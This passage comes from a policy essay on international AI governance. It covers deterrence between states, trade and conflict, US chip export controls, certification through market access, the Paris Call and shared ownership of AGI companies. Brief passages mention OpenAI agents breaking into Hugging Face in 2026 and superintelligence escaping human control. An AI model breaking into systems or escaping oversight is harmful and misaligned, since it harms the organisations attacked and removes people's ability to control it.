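Fear of an attack can cause one. Arnold describes a state that strikes first because it thinks its rival is about to strike its AI projects. Each side can see the other reasoning this way, which gives both another reason to hurry. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver gains by seeming reckless, but if both overdo it, they crash.

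Better defences could also make an attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat. With the low-*C* options gone, *C* would rise sharply in the condition above. A state would wait longer before acting, and when it did act, it would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI in practice. He takes the case in which China sabotages the United States and divides it into three steps:

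- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, it delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (about 60%).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that sabotage succeeds. The figures are Delaney's own judgement, and raising or lowering all three by ten percentage points changes the result to 39% or 15%. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), about two-thirds the chance of success, that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Not all of these confrontations would end in war, since the United States might simply go on building in protected sites.

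### Whether either alternative is stable

An ordinary national lead is unstable because followers gain by catching up, stealing the leader's models or sabotaging them. A shock such as a cheaper training method could also erase the lead. The yearly risk of extinction falls only if the leader uses the time its lead provides to work on safety, and the next election may bring in a government that doesn't do this.

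A decisive lead could be much more stable, since nobody would be able to challenge the winner. But the winner would then be a singleton, so the national alternative would also end in one world. The safety of that outcome would depend on whether the project had learned to control its AI. A narrower case for a lead remains, which is that it could give the leader a few years to solve the safety problem and then share the solution.

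Mutual sabotage could be an equilibrium while both sides' projects are visible and easy to damage, though cheaper training methods could end it. The standoff would carry a risk of war as well as a risk from AI. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, the chance within twenty years would be about 18%. Hendrycks and Khoja don't necessarily expect the standoff to last that long. They want it to hold for some years while states develop verification, and they describe deterrence as a path towards enforceable agreements. The best version of MAIM would therefore depend on coordination, as Barnett and Scher suspected.

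Some strategists would rather make each country less afraid of coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks on it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, and rejects threats of preventive war. If a country could withstand a rival's success, *L* would be lower. In the starting example, reducing *L* from 100 to 40 raises the line from 0.2 to 0.5, so a state with an estimate of 0.3 would wait. A country can become resilient without its rivals' permission, and its defences don't threaten them much. This is probably the best national policy for preventing a war over AI, and it could also reduce the pressure to race. It offers less protection against a superintelligent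 system that nobody controls, because the country would have to withstand the system itself, which has no territory to lose and may not respond to threats.

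## Trade in AI chips and the claim that economic integration keeps the peace

Many supporters of economic globalisation think trade can restrain governments less dangerously than the threats used in deterrence, because two countries that profit from each other both lose by fighting. If so, open markets might calm the rivalry over AI without a treaty or a world authority. Researchers have tested the general idea on more than a century of data. AI chips are a harder case, because the United States and China treat them as a source of power as well as profit.

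### Evidence that trade reduces conflict

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that peace could rest on republican government, free trade, and international law and organisations. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, examine this proposal with data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Their estimates compare various pairs of states with a typical pair:

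| Difference from a typical pair | Fall in the yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Both economies depend on trade with each other | 43% |
| The less democratic state is markedly more democratic | 33% |
| The two states share many international organisations | 24% |
| All three | 71% |

A 43% reduction is substantial, but it would not make a dangerous rivalry safe. If it applied to a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, the yearly risk would fall to 0.57%, and the risk over a century would fall from 63% to 44%.

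Trade and peace could also go together because merchants avoid countries that are about to fight. Oneal and Russett tested for this and found that past trade helps predict later disputes even after allowing for two countries' history of conflict. Their earlier work found that a dispute reduced trade by only 8%, which also suggests that the explanation is not just that peace produces trade. Other researchers found that the effect of trade disappeared when they controlled for the years since a pair's last dispute. Oneal and Russett reply that trade grows as peace lasts, so this control removes part of the effect being measured. In an independent check, Bennett and Stam found that economic interdependence was significantly related to peace in nine of twelve tests.

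In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke attributes much of the peace among rich countries to economic development and open capital markets, and less of it to trade. Open markets can also help governments communicate, because a government that threatens a trading partner frightens its own investors, and accepting that loss shows that it is serious. The other side can then give way without a fight. On this account, a ban on selling chips might replace a military threat instead of leading to one.

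### 1914 and the importance of expectations

Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. Four years earlier, Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest was no longer profitable in such a closely connected economy. The war was indeed ruinous, but knowing that it would be costly did not prevent it.

One war can't refute a claim about probabilities, but it does show a limit of the statistics. Oneal and Russett's earlier article, *The Kantian Peace* (1999), includes only the first year of each world war in its data. This is reasonable, because the later years of a war are not new decisions to start one, but it means that a war that killed millions counts for little more than a minor clash. Extinction risk depends mostly on the rarest and largest conflicts, and there have been too few of those to measure how trade affects them.

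Katherine Barbieri, another political scientist, found the opposite. In her 1996 study of the years 1870 to 1938, pairs of states with extensive economic ties were more likely to have militarised disputes. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 and trades goods worth 4, of which 3 go to or come from one neighbour. Barbieri measures the neighbour's share of the country's trade, which is 75%, while Oneal and Russett measure trade with the neighbour as a share of the whole economy, which is 3%. Their measure seems better for judging what a war would cost the whole economy, though hers may be more useful for judging who could hurt the country by cutting off its trade. Oneal and Russett (1999) answered her in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, using data from 1950 to 1992, and concluded that trade still reduces conflict.

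Dale Copeland argues that both approaches miss what leaders care about most, which is the trade they expect in the future. A simple condition shows the difference. Let *g* be what a state gains from trade each year, *T* the number of years it expects the trade to continue, and *W* what it would gain from a war after subtracting the other costs. The state does better to keep the peace if

*g* × *T* > *W*

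If trade brings a state *g* = 10 a year and war would bring it *W* = 60, a state that expects twenty more years of trade would give up 200 to gain 60, so it stays at peace. If it expects its partner to cut it off in three years, it would give up only 30, so war looks better even though present trade is the same.

The usual example is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until the US government froze its assets in July 1941 and the oil shipments stopped. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The embargo gave Japan's leaders a reason to act before their oil reserves ran out, but it was not the only cause, since Japan was already fighting a war of conquest in China.

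The most important AI chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. As long as Chinese companies can buy chips from those factories, China has an economic reason not to disrupt them. A permanent ban on selling the chips to China would weaken that reason, though China would still have many other reasons to avoid a war.

### How trade networks become weapons

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a state might expect a partner to cut it off. It describes the world economy as a set of networks whose nodes are companies, banks or computers. Some nodes become hubs, with far more connections than the rest, because newcomers tend to connect where others already have. A service with many users is more useful, and a central hub is often cheaper. Businesses build these networks to make money, but governments can use them to cut off other states.

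A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"), if it has the laws and agencies to do so. In 2019, Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

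Farrell and Newman think such imbalances tend to last, whereas earlier liberal scholars expected them to shrink as new connections formed. They also quote the historian Harold James on the years before 1914, when Britain was the centre of trade, finance and insurance. The network that gave every country a reason for peace therefore also let British military planners see where strategic goods went and how to interrupt them.

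The chip supply chain has several hubs, in different countries:

| Stage | Dominant supplier | Government with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Producing certain minerals, such as gallium and germanium | Chinese companies | China |

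American rules also apply to foreign factories that use American technology, and Washington has persuaded allies to add their own controls. China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

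Farrell and Newman's argument doesn't apply to products like soybeans, which a country can usually buy elsewhere if it can't buy them from one supplier. A measure of total trade counts a dollar of soybeans the same as a dollar of advanced chips. The United States and China could therefore increase their trade in farm products, as Trump wants, while becoming more afraid of each other's chokepoints.

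### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has changed its policy on chips several times in four years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and later tightens the limits |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would extend licensing to much of the world, but nobody ever enforces it |
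| Mid-2025 | Washington allows sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip |
| December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to judge H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries |

The January rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, and required an independent US-based laboratory to test the chips, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains. The US government also took a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country. By May it had approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported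 that no chips had arrived. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

Nvidia then sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips from the H200 product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped, without giving a reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The United States had allowed the trade, and much of the obstruction came from the Chinese government.

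A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent its computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the earlier controls this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.) The US government had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

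Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. They are also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule uses both of Farrell and Newman's effects, because it limits access and lets American exporters see who is using the chips. It also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

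The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration above 16 chips. By MIRI's figures, 750 chips working together efficiently could perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's ceiling for a training run, in about 16 days. The 75,000 H200s allowed to one approved Chinese buyer could perform a hundred times as many operations in the same period. These controls are meant to keep one country behind another, and they are far too loose to keep everyone below a level that MIRI considers safe.

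### The cases for selling and for withholding

Nvidia has a financial reason to sell chips to China. It once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and China provided 13% of its revenue. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November, estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth 50 billion dollars in 2026. Four quarters like the latest, at 2.4 billion dollars each, would total less than a fifth of that.

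The national-interest argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps China dependent on American technology. Huang said that excluding American chipmakers would help their Chinese competitors. When Chinese engineers write software for Nvidia's chips, they also make American products the standard, which gives later customers a reason to use them. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a compromise along these lines, in which officials hoped to slow China's progress towards independence by selling it older chips while withholding the newest designs.

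Copeland's theory would predict a problem with this argument. Dependence on American chips gives Washington influence over China only because Washington might stop the sales, and that possibility gives China a reason to avoid becoming dependent. To reassure China, the United States would have to give up some of that influence, and its frequent changes of policy make such reassurance hard to believe.

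Supporters of controls reply that the chips matter more than influence. An H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, but developers can still train large modern systems with it. Withholding chips should preserve the American lead and leave more time for precautions, as Amodei hopes, though American policy in 2026 doesn't require companies to use the time that way.

In the race model, the level of safety a leader can maintain is its lead divided by enmity. Selling chips therefore makes a race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If sales cut the lead by 30%, enmity would have to fall by more than 30%. Nobody has measured either effect, so neither side can claim that the model supports its policy.

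### China's answer

Chinese officials use free-trade arguments against the controls. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and disrupting supply chains, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation, not one country's solo. China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 founding member states, according to the Italian newspaper La Verità.

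China has been restricting chip imports to make its companies less dependent on American technology. Officials reportedly worry about hidden vulnerabilities in Nvidia's H200 chips, because they pass through American territory on the way to China (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). They have also considered requiring companies that import chips to invest in Chinese chips, such as Huawei's.

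A country can sincerely want open markets and still prepare to lose access to them. But these preparations reduce the trade that was supposed to keep the peace. If two countries both become self-sufficient in chips, neither will lose much by breaking with the other.

The rest of the relationship has held up better. Mint reports that in September the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on 30 billion dollars of trade, set up a trade council and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, all in one package. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, three days after the chip rule came out, and were friendly though the dispute was unsettled (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). One economist told NDTV that Beijing should avoid reimposing controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) because that would destroy the trade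 truce. This is roughly what the theory of peace through trade predicts, since each side has held back partly to protect future business. The restraint also seems to depend a good deal on the two leaders getting on well.

### When Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Its staff needed an AI system to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct the attack. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The analysis took hours when it would usually take days, and no sensitive data left the company's computers (Hugging Face, *Security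 incident disclosure*, 2026).

Sherman (2026) concludes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that it is too simple to treat American AI as good for American security and Chinese AI as bad. If the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have lost the tool it used. According to Mint, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council in September that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself. He also told Fortune that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026).

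One example is enough to disprove the claim that access to Chinese models never helps American security, but it can't show how often such access helps or whether the benefits exceed the harm. It is also better evidence for open models than for trade with China, because Hugging Face needed a model that it could run itself and that would not refuse its requests. A capable American model with the same features might have worked as well. Sherman says GLM-5.2 also helped to detect the break-in, but the company mentions using it only for the later analysis.

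The features that helped the defenders would also help an attacker, who could run the same model without asking permission. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Providers could, for example, give trusted security teams access with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, though that doesn't make Delangue's account of the incident less credible.

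### Whether integration reduces extinction risk

The research on trade concerns conflicts that governments choose. Trade can give a government a reason not to start a war, and perhaps a reason to let a rival win an AI race safely. A superintelligent system that had escaped human control would have no exports to lose, so trade would not restrain it.

Integration also spreads the ability to build powerful AI, because chips, trained engineers and open models help more developers approach the frontier. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If the gap is still similar, a company that found a dangerous ability in its own system would have about three months before anyone could download a comparable model, which nobody could recall once people had copied it.

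More developers also mean more chances of an accident. If each has an independent 2% chance of losing control of superintelligence, the chance that at least one does so is about 4% with two developers and 18% with ten. Trade would have to make each developer much more careful to offset an increase from two developers to ten.

Prices don't correct this, because a buyer and a seller have no reason to count harm to anyone else. If a sale worth 2.4 billion dollars added a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the expected toll would be 8,000 of the eight billion people alive. Even at only a million dollars per life, the expected harm would be 8 billion dollars, more than three times the value of the sale, but the price would include none of it. This risk figure is invented, and the true one for a shipment of chips could be far lower, but a free market would go ahead with the sale either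 way. Governments could change this with a tax or a trade penalty, but they would then be regulating the market and no longer relying on it.

Economic integration makes AI chips easier to track from the factory, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, while a few companies supply the whole world. Both sides of the chip dispute tend to overlook this safety advantage. Controls that push China to build a separate supply chain would give future inspectors a second set of factories and machines to monitor, in a country with long practice at keeping them independent of outsiders. Anyone who favours chip controls to gain time for a treaty has to weigh that time against the added difficulty of tracking chips.

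### Rodrik's trilemma

The economist Dani Rodrik, in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011), argues that a country can have any two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy, but can't fully combine all three. Differences in national rules hinder trade even when tariffs are low, so deep integration requires countries to adopt similar rules and to settle who decides them.

Suppose that voters in one country want strict limits on AI, while a second country has none. If the market between them is completely open, developers can move to the second country and sell their products back to the first. The first country then has three choices:

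| Choice | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the limits to keep its developers | Integration and sovereignty | Democratic control, because voters wanted the limits |
| Block products made without the limits | Sovereignty and democracy | Deep integration |
| Set common limits through a body that both electorates control | Integration and democracy | Sovereignty over AI |

Countries mix these choices. Members of the European Union, for example, have integrated deeply while keeping elections and many powers of their own. The trilemma is therefore better understood as a description of pressures than as a strict law. It helps explain why economic globalisation so often leads to arguments about political globalism, even among people who only wanted to trade.

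Under the November chip rule, a Malaysian data centre may now need American permission to serve a large Chinese customer, although Malaysian voters had no part in choosing the officials who wrote the rule. A country can therefore lose some control over its own market without gaining a vote anywhere else. When one state controls a hub, deep integration can leave other states subject to that state's decisions rather than to a shared authority.

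Rodrik prefers to limit integration so that democracies can keep their own rules. This is reasonable for food standards or banking, because a country can usually keep out products it considers unsafe. It works less well for superintelligence, because a system that escaped from a foreign laboratory would not have to enter the country as an import. A country that closed its market would lose the trade and still face the danger.

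## Safety rules enforced through market access and shared ownership

Threatening to close a market might improve safety more than closing it, because the threat could persuade a foreign government to supervise its laboratories better. Some proposals therefore offer market access as a reward for meeting a safety standard. Another would let investors in any country own part of the companies building the most powerful AI, to give other governments less reason to race against those companies. Both approaches are meant to provide some of the benefits of a world authority without giving anyone the power to command states.

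### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. The organisation could not punish anyone. Governments would do that through their own trade laws, in three steps:

1. Members would allow the sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate.
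2. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to countries without one.
3. After a transition period, a country might need both rules in its own law to keep its certificate.

A government that punishes a cheat usually loses something by doing so, so every government hopes that another will do it. Under the third rule, a government that went on trading with the cheat would risk its own certificate. Enforcement, which members normally have to organise, would then happen by default unless they organised to avoid it.

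Regulators in each country would license the companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and training runs above a limit such as 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above that same limit. The certification scheme would let frontier AI development continue, so people's safety would depend on how good its standards were.

The scheme copies civil aviation. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground a plane, but the United States can ban the airlines of countries that fail, and China and the European Union have related rules. Any government whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore needs a competent regulator. Similarly, ports can detain ships from countries with poor oversight.

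AI is harder to stop at a border than a plane, which has to land where officials can see it. A model can arrive as a file or an online service, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Aviation regulators also know a great deal about what makes a plane safe, while nobody has a reliable safety test for superintelligence.

Each country would inspect its own companies, to keep their secrets from foreign officials. Washington should find this easier to accept than MIRI's draft, which would require a Chinese inspector to approve some American training runs. However, each country would have to trust its rival's regulator. The organisation would assess that regulator, but its assessors might not see enough of the laboratories' work to know whether the regulator was doing its job.

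### How trade rules helped the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual precedent. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that the protocol removed the competitive advantage of staying out by banning trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. Without the ban, a non-member could have kept making the chemicals and taken the business that members gave up.

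The economist Scott Barrett calls this problem "trade leakage". In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that an environmental treaty has to attract wide participation, make members comply and require them to change a lot. Treaties often achieve one or two of these by giving up the rest. Nearly every country joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992 and complied with it perfectly, but it did not oblige them to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for richer countries, but the United States stayed out, and Canada, which joined, was emitting about 30% more than its target by 2005.

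In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that the trade ban helped the Montreal Protocol to achieve all three. Each country that joined enlarged the market closed to outsiders, which gave the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join. Eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty.

The ban was only one of the reasons. The treaty also offered poorer countries money and technical help, and companies found affordable substitutes for the chemicals. AI has no obvious substitute that is as useful and much safer.

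Evidence from other treaties is mixed. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points out that the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members. The United States has never ratified the hazardous waste convention, but it still trades waste with many members under separate agreements. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found most treaties fail to produce their intended effects, and those enforced through trade or finance do best. But governments may be more willing to attach trade penalties to aims they already care about, so the penalties may not be the only reason these treaties do better.

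Treaties of this kind often exempt non-members that meet their standards, as *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) explains. Such an exemption would be useful in an AI treaty because Taiwan could qualify without joining as a state.

### The tipping point

A simple example shows why trade rules can work well late in the process and badly at the start. Suppose that staying out of an AI agreement saves a state 5, because its companies avoid the cost of the rules. Staying out also costs it 10 times *s*, where *s* is the share of the world market that has joined. Joining pays if

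10 × *s* > 5

or once more than half the market has joined.

| Share of the market that has joined | Saving from staying out | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 | Stay out |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | Join |

This example has two stable outcomes, one where no state has joined and one where every state has. In either case, no state gains by switching alone. An agreement covering 55% of the market can grow, but if members with 10% of the market leave, its share falls to 45% and the remaining members do better by leaving too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets might set off a similar cascade.

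Recruiting the first half is the hard part because early members take on the burdens of the rules while outsiders lose little. One solution is to delay those burdens until enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. A state in the example could ratify a similar agreement without losing anything, because its duties would begin only once enough others had joined to make membership worthwhile.

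Such a clause doesn't make governments want the agreement. If nobody joins, each state keeps its saving of 5. A government that values the extra safety at only 3 would rather the agreement never began, so it has a reason not to ratify it. The Kyoto Protocol also needed enough countries to ratify it before it took effect, and Barrett says this requirement did little to change their behaviour. Before the Kyoto talks, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same, and they refused.

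Members could also provide technical help to make the rules cheaper to follow. If that help reduced a non-member's saving to 3, the tipping point would fall to 30%. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start without waiting for everyone. Its first members would presumably join because they wanted the rules, with access to one another's markets as a bonus.

The threat to cut off trade also has to be believable. Barrett gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002 and kept after the World Trade Organization had ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Europeans can buy citrus fruit elsewhere, but a country that refused American AI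 might have to do without the most capable systems, and its own companies would probably object. Outsiders who expected it to give in would have little reason to join.

### What the European Union can already enforce

The European Union has a large market and does not need other countries' permission to regulate it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train normally have to test for serious risks, reduce them, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

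These rules apply to any company that sells in the European Union, wherever it is based. A company with a compliant product can sell it there even if its home country has no AI law, so the rules put less pressure on foreign governments than a certification scheme would.

A company may comply with safety rules even when its home country would rather stay out. Suppose a company has revenue of 50 billion dollars a year and earns 10 billion of it in the European Union, where the largest fine would be 1.5 billion. If proper testing cost 1 billion, the company would do better to pay for it than to lose the European market. But if Europe demanded a long pause that would cost the company 15 billion in worldwide sales, it would do better to leave. A market of this size can therefore get companies to test and report, but probably not to halt.

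Some companies follow European rules outside Europe too, because one standard is easier to manage than several. Trager and colleagues cite privacy as an example of this "Brussels effect". But an AI company could sell a restricted version of its product in Europe and a more dangerous one elsewhere. That might protect Europeans from ordinary misuse, but it would not reduce the risk of extinction.

### The Paris Call and Macron's condition

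On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Their declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), recognises that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards that keep up with new abilities.

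ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the evaluations would cover misuse and loss of control, and that signatories would put non-sensitive results in a public collection. Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent testers and build ways to shut their systems down. Governments promised to improve warnings about serious incidents, give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

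France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were the first countries to sign the Paris Call, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By the time of the UN's Bridgetown summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

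CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Call lacked enforcement power. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same article reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but said that states could supervise models in different ways. The Call resembles the climate convention of 1992, which countries found easy to join and obey. It still has some use, because evaluators need common methods before anyone can write a limit. The climate convention also led to later agreements, though these did not stop emissions from rising.

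In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that countries should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. This would make a voluntary declaration more like the certification scheme. The six countries that signed first produce only about 7% of world output. If output is a fair guide to market size, an outsider in the earlier example would lose 0.7 and save 5. France, Finland and the Netherlands share a single market with 24 other countries, so an effective rule would probably have to come from the whole European Union. The Union, Canada, Norway and Bahrain together produce about a fifth of world output, which would raise the outsider's loss to 2. That is still less than the 5 saved, so it would not persuade a state, though it could persuade a company.

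The condition also needs a clear test of who has met it. As the Call stands, Google and Meta could probably regain access by signing it and making promises similar to their competitors'. This might attract signatures quickly but improve safety little. Strict limits could improve safety more, but more governments would hesitate to apply the condition.

### Where market access fails

The tipping example assumes a state whose companies sell nearly everything abroad. A large country's companies can still sell to customers at home. Let *h* be the share of their sales made at home and *f* the share of the foreign market that has joined. Staying out costs the country 10 × (1 − *h*) × *f*, and joining is worthwhile only if this is more than 5.

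| Share of sales made at home | Share of the foreign market that has to join first |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% |
| 20% | More than 62.5% |
| 40% | More than 83% |
| 60% | Joining never pays |

A country whose companies make 60% of their sales at home loses at most 4, even when every other country has joined. The United States produces about 26% of world output, and its companies may well make a larger share of their sales at home than that. American and Chinese AI companies also do little business in each other's countries, so neither government could threaten the other with much. Chip export controls can increase what a country loses by staying out, but they risk encouraging a separate supply chain.

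Customs officers would struggle to identify products that were made with AI but contain none. A car designed with an uncertified AI system, for example, would look much like any other. Barrett describes the same difficulty with carbon, since producing two identical goods can cause very different emissions. The members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with the forbidden chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

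Market-access rules largely fail to constrain military projects because those projects don't depend on customers. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Similar exemptions recur in the twenty jurisdictions that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines. Many of the rules that apply to the exempt systems instead are unpublished.

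Trager and colleagues deliberately leave military AI out. In 2023 they expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector and hoped that civilian rules would prepare the way for military ones. Starting with civilian AI is sensible, but it leaves a gap in any defence against extinction, because a government could take over a leading laboratory and move its work outside the scheme.

An AI system could also cause a disaster before anyone sold it. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The certification scheme covers this period better, because a developer would have to give its regulator details of a large training run in advance. But other countries would restrict trade only after finding that the regulator had failed, which would be too late if the failure had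 caused extinction. Aviation can rely on restrictions imposed after a failure because people survive to learn from each crash. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a passenger jet from there crashed.

Market access could therefore support binding rules among the states able to build superintelligence, but it is unlikely to replace an agreement between the largest of them. If the United States and China both joined, almost every other country would have a strong reason to follow. If both stayed out, other countries could make many commercial products safer, but the most dangerous projects would continue.

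### Shares in the companies that build AGI

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI under the laws of their host country and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host, probably the United States, could still set safety rules and block dangerous products, but it would promise not to seize the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

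He calls this "basically the status quo", since anyone with enough money could already buy shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet. His earlier work presented effective global governance as the remedy for an AI race between states. He now offers shared ownership as a second-best option in case governments can't agree on something better in time.

He compares it with three other models. The first is a national project like the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The second is an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The third is a joint venture like Intelsat, through which a group of governments built a satellite network and shared its profits.

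| Model | Owners | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | The host has direct control | Other countries have no stake, and taxpayers have to fund it |
| International laboratory | Several governments | Other countries may find it fairer | It would be slow to set up, and staff from many countries could leak its secrets |
| Satellite consortium | Several governments, with votes largely based on investment | Members receive a return and have official standing | It needs a treaty and public money |
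| Open global investment | Private and public investors | Much of it already exists, and it relies on familiar property law | Influence follows wealth, and the host can change the rules |

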